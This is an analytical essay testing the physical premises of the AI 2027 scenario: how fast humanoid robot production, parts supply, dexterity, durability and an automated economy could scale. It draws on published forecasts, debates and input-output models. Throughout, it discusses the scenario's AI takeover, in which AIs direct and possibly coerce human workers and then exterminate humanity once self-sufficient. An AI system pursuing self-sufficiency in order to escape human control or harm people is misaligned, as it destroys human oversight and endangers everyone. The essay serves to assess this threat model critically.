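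If growth slows somewhat, Denain and Rivière expect companies to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Production would have to grow sixtyfold to reach the 12 million a year that AI 2027 would require if its robots were all humanoids. Denain and Rivière also collected growth rates from past emergencies, which can be used to calculate how long that increase would take at each rate. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Kokotajlo guessed that wartime aircraft production had at first grown tenfold in one to two years, and that humans alone might increase robot production about tenfold a year if they treated robots as the key to winning a war.

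| Precedent | Growth per year | Years for a sixtyfold increase | Speedup needed to do it in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's guess for robots | 10 times | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65 times | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.47 times | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8 times | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91 times | 6.3 | 6.3 |
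| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7 times | 7.7 | 7.7 |

A fivefold speedup would be enough to reach a million robots a month if the robot industry could otherwise grow as fast as American war production did, but not if it could only match the growth in Soviet tanks or artillery shells for Ukraine. AI 2027 uses the American precedent, so its two numbers are at least consistent with each other. The calculation assumes that the industry can keep up the same growth rate through a sixtyfold increase, which is a strong assumption when each robot needs dozens of precision parts from other companies.

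Denain and Rivière's own forecast assumes no superintelligent managers. If demand for robots suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. AI 2027 reaches 12 million robots two years earlier.

### Gears, motors and the rest of the supply chain

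Car factories are probably not the scarcest thing. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory could make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, close to the figure for cars. Twelve million humanoids would then need about 130 million square feet, or roughly 30 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Shanghai. OpenBrain could presumably buy that many. (Todd's more ambitious figure, a billion robots a year within five years of the conversion, would need about 2,500 such plants, unless the lighter parts of a robot allow much denser production.)

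Parts supply is a bigger problem. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière calculated how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could support if all of it went to humanoids. The last column of the table below compares their results with 12 million.

| Part | Humanoids a year from present output | Increase needed for 12 million |
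|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 12 times |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 10 times |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 10 times |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2.6 times |

A car plant converted in seven months would still need these parts from suppliers, which also have to expand and need their own machine tools and trained workers. A supplier that starts expanding only when the orders arrive could easily finish later than the car plant. The assumed fivefold speedup looks most optimistic here, because the slowest of many suppliers limits robot production.

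Reducers, however, are much easier to make than computer chips, because they need precision to within micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Chinese companies are already expanding quickly and accepting low profits to do it. Denain and Rivière think that a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030. That range includes the 24 times in the table, but their estimate allows two more years to reach it. Car plants could also convert some of their lines to make gears.

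A superintelligence could avoid part of the shortage by giving robots simple grippers, which need far fewer actuators (the powered units that move a robot's joints) than human-like hands do. Better software has sometimes made up for simpler hardware, and the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Tesla instead uses about 50 actuators in each Optimus hand, and if most of the industry did the same, the number of reducers per robot could triple. The AIs would have good reason to choose the simpler design, at least for the first few million robots.

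### Timothy Lee's 10 to 20 years

Some sceptics expect the scale-up to take much longer than these figures. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Timothy Lee says getting from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots will probably take 10 to 20 years. He compares this with Waymo, whose self-driving technology basically works but which will still need years to replace most taxis because it has to build factories and get approval from regulators.

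Lee's estimate seems reasonable for a company selling robots in peacetime but looks too slow for a government that believes it will lose a war without them. If robot production grew as fast as American tank production did, it could go from 200,000 to 100 million a year in about four years, with human managers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard people would try, and in AI 2027 both the United States and China try extremely hard.

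Lee's other condition, a working prototype, is harder to meet. Most American warplanes took two to three years to go from the start of design to the fifth aircraft, and more than another year to reach the 500th. At five times the speed, these stages would take at least seven to ten months. Superintelligence arrives in the story in December 2027, so the 500th robot of a new design would appear between about August and October 2028, leaving two to five months to reach a million a month. Building 500 robots is a much smaller job than building 500 bombers, which would save some time, but the schedule is still very tight.

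The AI Futures Project replies in its notes to the slowdown ending that, by 2027 in the story, companies such as Tesla have already built large fleets of robots and the factories to produce them, and that excellent simulations reduce the amount of physical testing. Tesla may be moving in that direction. PTL Signal, an unsigned blog and therefore a weak source, reports that the company is converting car-making capacity to Optimus production and has begun work on a larger robot factory in Texas. If so, the time from the last car to steady robot output would be a useful test of the seven-month estimate.

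A steady output of robots would help the AIs only if the robots could build the next factory. Denain and Rivière judge that most humanoids on sale today can't do much useful work.

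## Whether the robots could do the work

AI 2027 assumes that once AI is intelligent enough, good robot bodies follow within months. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's AI surpasses top human experts at nearly every cognitive task in February 2028. By May, new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement and can make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house. Large AIs in data centres control the robots over the internet, and a smaller AI in each robot's body takes over if the connection fails.

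In a footnote, the AI Futures Project defends this pace by pointing to the same simulations and robot fleets that it uses to justify fast factory production. The AIs would still have to experiment in the real world, but "substantially less" than human roboticists, and the fleets would supply far more training data than anyone has had. This is plausible, but whether three months is enough depends largely on how much experimenting would remain, and there is no estimate of that.

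### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

The fullest debate about whether robots could do the work took place in Asterisk in 2026, between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures AI capabilities, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about self-driving cars and delivery robots. They disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient, Cotra's term for having enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to maintain and expand itself without human labour. Cotra proposed the milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) because she thought arguing over whether we "already have AGI" was unproductive.

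AI 2027 requires AI to be self-sufficient by mid-2030, because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would eventually run out of electricity and spare parts. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years and could well come sooner. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

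Each of these forecasts covers both the time until AI is intelligent enough and the time the robots take after that. The premise in AI 2027 is only about the robots, so the forecasts don't test it directly. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI were intelligent enough within ten years, so most of his 50 years must be for the physical side. Cotra expects robots and intelligence to improve in parallel. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip ordinary robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee finds it plausible that this technology would take decades to develop, even with smart AI.

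### Hands and touch

Lee doubts that the robots' hands are good enough. Today's humanoids can walk and dance, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and people have far more touch sensors and finer control than robots do. Cotra replies that companies already make thousands of humanoids, and that the main reason they aren't very useful is the AI controlling them rather than their bodies. She isn't certain, and would like to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost rather than a lack of knowledge.

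Some of Lee's doubts probably come from Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Brooks, whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, objects to Tesla and Figure training their humanoids largely on videos of people at work. Learning from large datasets has worked for speech, images and text, but in each case engineers already knew how to capture the right signal. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

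A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled several matches and took four times as long. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. (He has an interest in the question, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they don't have legs.)

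The match experiment is also some evidence that robots could do the work. The woman lit the match in under half a minute, although she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. A robot that took four times as long as a person but worked 168 hours a week instead of 40 would get about as much done. Brooks thinks current methods won't learn these tasks at all, and he told a commenter that speed was not his point. But when another commenter suggested that infrared, ultrasound or other sensors might replace human touch, he said he was only arguing against relying on ordinary cameras.

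The AIs in AI 2027 can design whatever sensors they like, but they would still need the data. A group at MIT has made a start on this with a glove that holds a robot hand parallel to the wearer's own, so that the robot's touch sensors record what happens as the person works. The AIs could presumably give thousands of these gloves to workers in the special economic zones and collect years of experience in days. Solving touch therefore looks like it would take some months of building and recording, but probably not decades.

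In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) goes further and argues that control has always been the missing part. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. Robots could also have tools mounted directly on their arms, so they wouldn't need to grip anything designed for fingers. Lee similarly accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have, say, bigger knobs.

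Binder's examples are good evidence that a machine without human-like hands can do skilled work, but weaker evidence that it could do most work. Until now, remote control has been worthwhile only where a person couldn't go. Binder attributes this to the cost of the operator, which an AI would remove. But an operator who takes an hour over a ten-minute job, which is acceptable inside a reactor, would be too slow for an assembly line. Someone with a prosthetic hook also has feeling in the rest of the arm, and usually a second hand.

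Some recent evidence suggests that general-purpose AI can control robots. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, OpenAI's Astra model, which was not designed for robots, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. That was only a demonstration, and small errors matter little in painting. The best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity. But a person can easily find a grain of sand by touch, and Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says robot hands can't match human sensitivity.

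### Humanoids in real factories

Published results from factories are more informative than demonstrations, although most come from the companies involved and are probably flattering. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* describes a trial at BMW's plant in South Carolina, and City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* covers ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports on Xiaomi's car plant. Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* gives the figures for the robot maker UBTech.

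| Robot | Work | Reported result | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW | Loading sheet-metal parts | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, over 11 months | About 50 seconds a part |
| Kuavo at ZhaoFeng | Loading and moving parts | Over 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours, over a year; above 98% success | 35 to 40 seconds, against about 15 for a skilled worker |
| Xiaomi's humanoid | Supplying nuts to a car line | 98% success in July 2026, up from 90.2% in March; about 99% for people | Kept up with a 76-second cycle in March |
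| UBTech Walker S2 | Stacking boxes, checking quality | Not comparable | 30 to 50% of a worker's productivity |

The failure rate of Xiaomi's robots fell nearly fivefold in four months. Cotra would expect improvement like this if software is what limits robots, although Xiaomi may have changed the hardware too. At 76 seconds a cycle, a robot that succeeds 98 percent of the time still fails about eight times in an eight-hour shift, compared with four for a person. Chip.pl notes that nobody outside Xiaomi knows how often people had to step in or how often the robot needed servicing. On two newer tasks, the robots succeed 90 percent of the time.

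The robots' working hours are much less impressive. BMW's robot worked fewer hours in 11 months than a full-time employee would, and did only one task. ZhaoFeng has about a dozen robots, and the number of parts makes sense only if the 1,000 hours are their combined total, or roughly 80 hours each in a year. A skilled worker loading a part every 15 seconds could have done the same work in 250 hours, or a little over six weeks of full-time work.

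The robot maker AGIBOT has proposed measuring directly how much work robots do, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. Its metric multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work autonomously and by their efficiency compared with a benchmark. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong, but shipments can rise without the robots doing much work. More than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, according to the research firm Counterpoint.

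UBTech's robots also need a person to change their hands between tasks. The company wants the robots to reach 80 percent of human productivity by 2027. An analyst quoted in Infostart's *Csalódást okoztak a humanoid robotok, de tömegével gyártják őket* (2026) thinks this could be enough, because robots don't take breaks or holidays.

ZhaoFeng's experience helps test the claim that AIs would need little real-world practice. When the robots arrived, they couldn't hold the bearings steadily, and they needed about 15,000 practice grasps. Oil on the floor, passing people and changing light caused problems that laboratory tests had missed. But even if every practice grasp was physical and took 40 seconds, 15 robots could do them all in 11 hours. Most of the delay probably came from adjusting the grip and the software between attempts, which a superintelligence could do far faster.

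Simulation shortens practice further, but only for situations that someone has thought to simulate. Jim Fan, who directs robotics at Nvidia, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot performs a practised routine well until it meets an unexpected kerb. In TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime*, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, says that when robots face tasks they haven't trained for, "the system falls apart rapidly." A more intelligent AI would presumably cope better with surprises, which is Cotra's point about brains, but it would still have to meet some of them before it could simulate them.

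### Wear and repair

Lee's other objection to the hardware is that it doesn't last. He said a prototype costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate a yearly doubling of production if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as production grows, but said this wouldn't make a robot worth buying if a motor in its elbow wore out every week.

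A rough calculation supports him. If each repair used a new motor and gear, the robot would need 52 gears a year, more than the 20 to 40 that go into a new humanoid. Keeping a million of these robots running for a year would therefore take more gears than building another million, and precision gears are already among the scarcest parts.

Durability also matters for Binder's estimate that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, or about 1,000 hours of round-the-clock work, by replacing labour at $30 an hour. At UBTech's productivity, the robot would have to run for 2,000 to 3,400 hours, which is longer than BMW's robot ran in its whole trial. The payback would still be quick, but only if the robot needed no expensive repairs in that time. City News Service reports that the time between failures at ZhaoFeng has met the required standard. But each robot there has run for only about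 80 hours, so a part that wears out after 500 hours wouldn't have failed yet.

Faster thinking could do a lot to reduce wear on robots. A superintelligence could move the joints more gently, design stronger ones and work out from a motor's vibration why it was failing. But it would still have to run a new design in a real factory to find out how long it lasts there.

Some endurance tests can run much faster than normal use. The robot company Reflex wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bends every five seconds would take about three years to get there, but a test rig that bends it ten times a second would take 23 days. Tests of whole robots are harder to speed up, because motors overheat if they run many times faster than normal, and a clean test rig has none of the dust and grease of a workplace. If a joint fails after 2,000 hours of real work,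 the fault takes 12 weeks to appear even in a robot that never stops. Confirming that a new joint lasts longer takes at least another 12 weeks, however quickly it was designed. Three faults like this, one after another, would take most of 2028.

The AIs could avoid some of the wait by making imperfect robots and having people repair them. Lee accepts that an AI needing only a thousand robots could keep replacing the ones that broke each week. By mid-2030, the early robots would also have worked for up to two years, long enough for many faults to show up. Wear is therefore a more serious objection to making a million good robots a month by December 2028 than to having reliable ones by 2030.

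### Delivery robots and self-driving cars

Lee's scepticism also comes from watching simpler robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a combination of the engineering work needed to make them reliable, the cost of human maintenance and low profits. He draws on cases like this when he estimates that it takes 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to mass production.

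If production doubled every year, as in Cotra's example, output would take a similar time, about 13 years, to grow from 10,000 humanoids a year to 100 million. Cotra and Lee disagree more about when to start counting. Cotra thinks today's robot bodies may already be good enough for a better AI to use, in which case the doublings already under way would count. Lee starts counting only when a prototype can do what a person can.

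Starship's slow growth is fairly weak evidence against AI 2027, because it seems to have had a lot to do with money. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that there is much more incentive to automate a chip plant than lunch deliveries, and Cotra agreed. In the scenario, Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in the special economic zones, so a lack of money is unlikely to hold the robots back.

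Lee's comparison with Waymo is harder to dismiss. He says the company's software already handled 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent, which means a hundredth as many mistakes. Factory robots that succeed 98 percent of the time may face a similar wait. Cotra thinks software was the main obstacle for self-driving cars too. If so, an AI already better than people at handling unfamiliar situations could skip much of that wait, and AI 2027 starts its robot build-up with an AI like that.

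### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even perfect robots might be unable to run a chip plant, because the work requires tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and rarely write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. He points to the thousands of people in Taiwan who know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. Tacit knowledge exists throughout the economy.

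Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this work before then, because automating it is profitable. She adds that AI may also become good enough at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure the profits are so large, since he would expect chip plants to have automated most routine tasks already. The plants keep people on the night shift because machines sometimes break. Cotra answers that chip companies can't expand fast enough to meet demand for AI chips, so anything that lets them build and staff more plants would be very valuable.

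Lee's thought experiment is also harsher than the scenario, because it assumes the experts disappear overnight. In the scenario, AIs watch every factory worker through cameras from 2028 and give instructions about each piece of equipment, so they have about two years to learn what the workers know, and they could also ask them. Rare problems would be harder, because a fault that occurs once in ten years may not occur while the AIs are watching, and the person who fixed it last time may have forgotten how. The AIs could solve some of these faults by trial and error, but in a chip plant each trial can take weeks because a wafer takes that long to go through production.

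Suppliers are another difficulty. Collier asked how anyone would automate the thousands of less profitable businesses that supply chip plants and power stations, where there is little reason to train an AI for each job. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of this work. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, from very broad training, and she thinks robots will learn physical skills in a similar way. That is a reasonable guess, but the factory results so far cover only a few simple tasks, and each task needed its own preparation.

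### How many people the AIs would still need

The AIs could do a lot before becoming fully self-sufficient. Cotra suggests a weaker milestone, in which AI directs a small number of unskilled people through cameras and earpieces while robots do the rest. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society by directing people this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone at reasonable cost, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. AI 2027 describes AI directing people in a similar way in the factories of 2028, so much of Lee's scepticism applies to the extermination in 2030 and not to the early build-up.

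Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people an AI civilisation could need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could sustain one with only thousands of people. Lee expects it to need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the work that robots can't do is spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of its tasks, that person has to be in Chile, and other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables.

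The humanoids at BMW and ZhaoFeng put parts where a faster machine can use them, which is the kind of work Lee expects to remain human. But they work indoors, on prepared sites, with technicians nearby. A robot at a remote mine would need to do many different jobs and go months without a technician, and none of the published factory results come close to testing that.

Cotra wants someone to map the whole process of making and powering AI and track how many people each step needs. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could perhaps coerce that many people or find enough willing ones.

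## How fast an automated industry could double

By late 2028 in AI 2027, the special economic zones put most of their new capacity into building more capacity. If they had to supply everything themselves, they would double about once a year, but they grow faster because they can also buy from the ordinary economy. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project explains that this trade helps most at the beginning, when the robot economy still depends on outside shipments and can buy plenty of old equipment to reuse. Trade helps less as the robot economy grows, because it can make more for itself and needs more than the human economy could sell it.

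The story doesn't specify how much shorter than a year the doubling time becomes, but an appendix implies a figure. Economic growth in the story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (10^1.5, or a factor of about 32) within a few years. The present economy doubles in about 20 years, so one growing that much faster would double in about 7.6 months. Between the start of 2028 and the middle of 2030, an economy that doubles once a year grows nearly sixfold, and one that doubles every 7.6 months grows about fifteenfold.

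The AI Futures Project argues that growth rates have risen by several orders of magnitude over human history, so another rise of this size is plausible. That is a good reason not to treat 20 years as fixed. But the earlier accelerations took centuries or longer, so they are weak evidence that the next one could take three years.

The project also says it basically agrees with the discussion of an industrial explosion in an earlier report from Forethought, a research group. In that report, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a century of progress arriving in a decade. That is a tenfold speedup. If the economy sped up by the same factor, it would double every two years, about a third as fast as the 7.6 months implied by AI 2027. (The comparison is loose, because technology can advance faster than factories multiply.)

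### A factory's weight in cars

The one-year figure relies on a comparison with car factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. The AI Futures Project estimates the plant's weight from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor space. At the same weight per square foot, the plant's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 0.6 million tons, and probably less, since a tall building needs stronger supports. The plant therefore produces its own weight in cars in under five months. The project suggests that a robot economy run by superintelligences might copy itself in less than a year.

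Most of those 1.5 million tons reach the plant as metal, glass, batteries and finished parts. The five-month estimate leaves out the mines, steelworks, power stations, parts suppliers and makers of presses and machine tools. If all of these together weighed four times as much as the car plant, the whole chain would weigh about 3 million tons and would need two years to produce its own weight. Its output would also still be cars, rather than the buildings and machinery needed to duplicate the chain.

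The project thinks even a one-year doubling time could dramatically underestimate the eventual speed. Some plants and insects double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. The project imagines a new kind of alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months, with other engineered species turning it into useful products. Living things prove that something can copy itself quickly from common materials, but we still don't know how long it would take to design a version that builds rockets. The project admits that asking this is like asking the inventors of the steam engine about modern car factories.

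### From directed workers to very small machines

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, measures in money instead of weight, which includes more of the supply chain. It adds a third stage of growth, with machines built on a very small scale, after AI-directed human labour and autonomous robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note and say they are less confident in its conclusions.

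Davidson and Hadshar think AI could raise output about tenfold while people still do the physical work. They multiply three possible gains. Real-time coaching might double the average worker's output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better planning might triple the average firm's output, since top firms are about three times as productive. The number of manual workers might double as people who lose office jobs move into manual work. The product is 12, which they round to 10.

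These gains probably overlap, since a firm can be three times as productive as its rivals partly because it hires better people and owns better machines. Davidson and Hadshar allow for some of this overlap by comparing the average firm with very good ones, not the very best. The larger problem is that twice as many workers would need equipment to use. Many factories could add night shifts, but power stations already run for most of the week, and coaching workers doesn't raise a generator's capacity. A tenfold gain seems possible in a badly run industry, but hard to believe for all industries at once.

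Once robots can replace human workers, growth depends on how fast robots and factories can make more of themselves. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate a doubling time of about a year with today's physical technology and unlimited AI thinking.

The method Davidson and Hadshar trust more compares what factories produce with what factories are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to roughly half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of that value had gone into new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. This estimate leaves out labour costs and the time it takes to build a factory, but robots could roughly make up for both by working through the night. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the two years by a factor of 2 to 4, their judgement of the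 effect of superhuman management, and arrive at a year or less.

Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could earn back its cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

This is too optimistic, as they point out, because a robot's price today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. A factory might spread its cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots has to double in a year, so does the number of factories, and each robot's share of the factory cost becomes ten times larger. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than building them in a year or two. These corrections lengthen the estimated doubling time to between one and two years,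 and cheap AI thinking brings it back to about one.

Davidson and Hadshar are less settled on the doubling time than their headline suggests. Their main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but their appendix concludes that initial doubling times are likely to be a few years. Their precedents for goods in heavy demand are solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which each doubled about every two years.

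Growth would then accelerate as robots got cheaper. In many industries, costs halve each time production doubles a certain number of times. Davidson and Hadshar expect that number to be between one and five for robots, and it is about three for the economy as a whole. Each time the cost of making robots halved, their growth rate would double. If the first three doublings of the robot stock took a year each, the next three took six months each, and so on, the stock would be 8 times its starting size after three years, 64 times after four and a half, and 512 times after five and a quarter.

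In AI 2027, however, only two and a half years pass between the first conversions and the extermination. If cost halves once every three doublings, ordinary learning from experience would barely have begun to help by then, so the acceleration in the story would have to come from better designs. That is possible, because a superintelligence could learn more from each robot than human engineers do, but the historical cost figures don't measure that.

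The last stage relies on small things being able to copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies have brains and their populations can double in days, so Davidson and Hadshar think tiny machines might eventually do the same. They check this by extrapolating the fall in costs. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times as many as companies had made by 2025. Building that many would cut the doubling time to a few days on their cautious assumptions, a few hours on their middle ones and less than a second on their aggressive ones. Nothing doubles in less than a second, so the exercise mostly shows that a cost trend is a poor guide a billionfold beyond the data.

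Davidson and Hadshar expect industrial growth to speed up later than AI research, and by less. A company that has trained a better AI can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make millions. Robot technology has also been improving more slowly, by their estimate doubling in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's note read it as similar to AI 2027 but perhaps two to four times slower.

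### What the input-output tables imply

The most detailed estimate comes from Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity that goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. From these he estimates how fast the economy could grow if robots replaced the workers and the economy reinvested all its output.

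A made-up economy with one industry shows the method. Say it produces $100 of machinery a year. It uses up $45 on materials and energy and $10 on replacing worn-out equipment, which leaves $45 for expansion. If it takes $80 of buildings and equipment to produce $100 a year, the industry can grow by 45/80, or about 0.56 a year, and double in 1.2 years. In symbols,

g = (1 − a − d) / k

where *a* is the share of output that the industry uses up as inputs, *d* is the share that replaces worn-out capital, and *k* is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output. (The doubling time is 0.69/*g*, because growth compounds continuously.)

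With many industries, each of these numbers becomes a table:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here *x* lists the output of every industry, and *A*, *D* and *K* hold the inputs, replacements and capital that each industry needs from the others. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate *g* at which every industry can expand together. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can grow that fast, which has far more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy and far fewer services and consumer goods.

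Binder uses the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and finds that an automated economy could double in about a year. He assumes no technology beyond that needed to replace the workers. In his central case, a robot costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it rarely stops.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories work today's hours | 1.2 years |
| Factories work emergency hours | 10 to 11 months |
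| Emergency hours, with construction lags, poorer ores and a costlier power supply | 1.2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Today's hours, with robots and computing ten times as expensive | Just over 2 years |

Construction lags matter more in a fast economy than in a slow one, because money tied up in an unfinished factory could have been used to expand something else. In the calculation, a lag of τ years multiplies the effective cost of capital by e^(gτ), where g is the annual growth rate. With growth of 0.6 a year and a six-month lag, that adds about 35 percent. The lag can be shorter than the construction time because the builder buys materials as the work goes on. Lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment are therefore reasonable for good modern builders, though fast for most.

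The 20-month figure doesn't seem to include these lags. Reinvesting half of output instead of all of it halves the growth rate, so a 20-month doubling time corresponds to 10 months with everything reinvested. The same cut would lengthen a 1.2-year doubling time to about 2.4 years. Binder thinks countries and companies would reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind. If two equal economies could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large after two years.

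The case in which robots cost ten times as much may be the most relevant one for early robots. A robot that does a tenth of the work is about as bad for growth as one that costs ten times as much, and the humanoids now in factories do much less than round-the-clock work at human speed. Binder says such a cost increase would not affect growth significantly. That is fair if the question is whether growth would be explosive, but the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to just over two, which is a large difference in a scenario with two and a half years between the first converted factory and the end.

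Wassily Leontief, who invented the input-output method, used it in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But he was projecting an economy similar to the one in his tables, and nobody has tested the method on an economy that consists mostly of machinery, metals and construction and doubles every year. Binder is cautious about technology, since he uses the production methods of 2017, which suit human workers at human wages and which a superintelligence could surely improve on. But he also assumes complete automation and no misallocated investment, which is optimistic about coordination.

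### The slow first years

Even with a one-year doubling time, the economy wouldn't necessarily double in the first year, because today's economy has few robots and makes too little of the machinery needed for more of them. Binder therefore also models the transition, beginning with a simplified one-equation version.

Suppose an autonomous sector starts with nothing and reinvests everything it makes, so that its capital *K* grows at rate *g*. The ordinary economy also gives it a fixed amount of new capital, *I*, each year. Then

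dK/dt = gK + I, so K = (I/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

At the start *K* is close to zero, so nearly all the growth comes from *I*. The sector grows by about the same amount each month, like a savings account whose owner deposits far more than it earns in interest. The growth looks explosive only after *gK* exceeds *I*.

Total output has doubled when the autonomous sector produces as much as the ordinary economy. If the ordinary economy has *c* dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output and invests a share *i* of its output in the new sector, this takes

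T = ln(1 + gc/i) / g

years. Binder takes 13 percent as a rough upper limit for *i*, because that is the share of American output that goes into buildings and equipment. With *g* at 0.6, close to his rate with construction lags, and *c* at 3, a round number for a rich country, the table shows how the sector would grow.

| Years after the start | Autonomous sector's output, as a share of the ordinary economy's |
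|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 2.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 4.5 | 100% |

In Binder's own version, the first doubling takes about five years if 13 percent of output is invested, and about twelve years if only 0.1 percent is. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds only about seven years because the doubling time depends on the logarithm of investment.

In AI 2027, the build-up begins in early 2028. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean, so it is presumably at least as large as the human economy. At the growth rate in the table, it would be about a sixth as large by then. Even if the robot economy doubled every 7.6 months from the first day, it would need three years to match the human economy. To match it in two years, it would have to double about every four and a half months.

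More money wouldn't close the gap. Thirteen percent of American output is about $4 trillion a year, which already fits the "trillions of dollars" that Wall Street invests in the story. Investing much more would require industries that provide food, clothes and phone service to switch to making machine tools, which would itself take time. Only better technology or a faster conversion of existing factories than the equation allows for could close the gap, and AI 2027 assumes that its superintelligences provide both.

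The fuller model, with 71 groups of industries and a planner who chooses what to expand, produces a similar pattern of growth. Consumption stays at its present level so that nobody gets poorer. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the United States makes little of either compared with what the growing economy needs. Electricity grows slowest of the important industries because it is already large and new power stations need a lot of capital. According to Binder, electricity output would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

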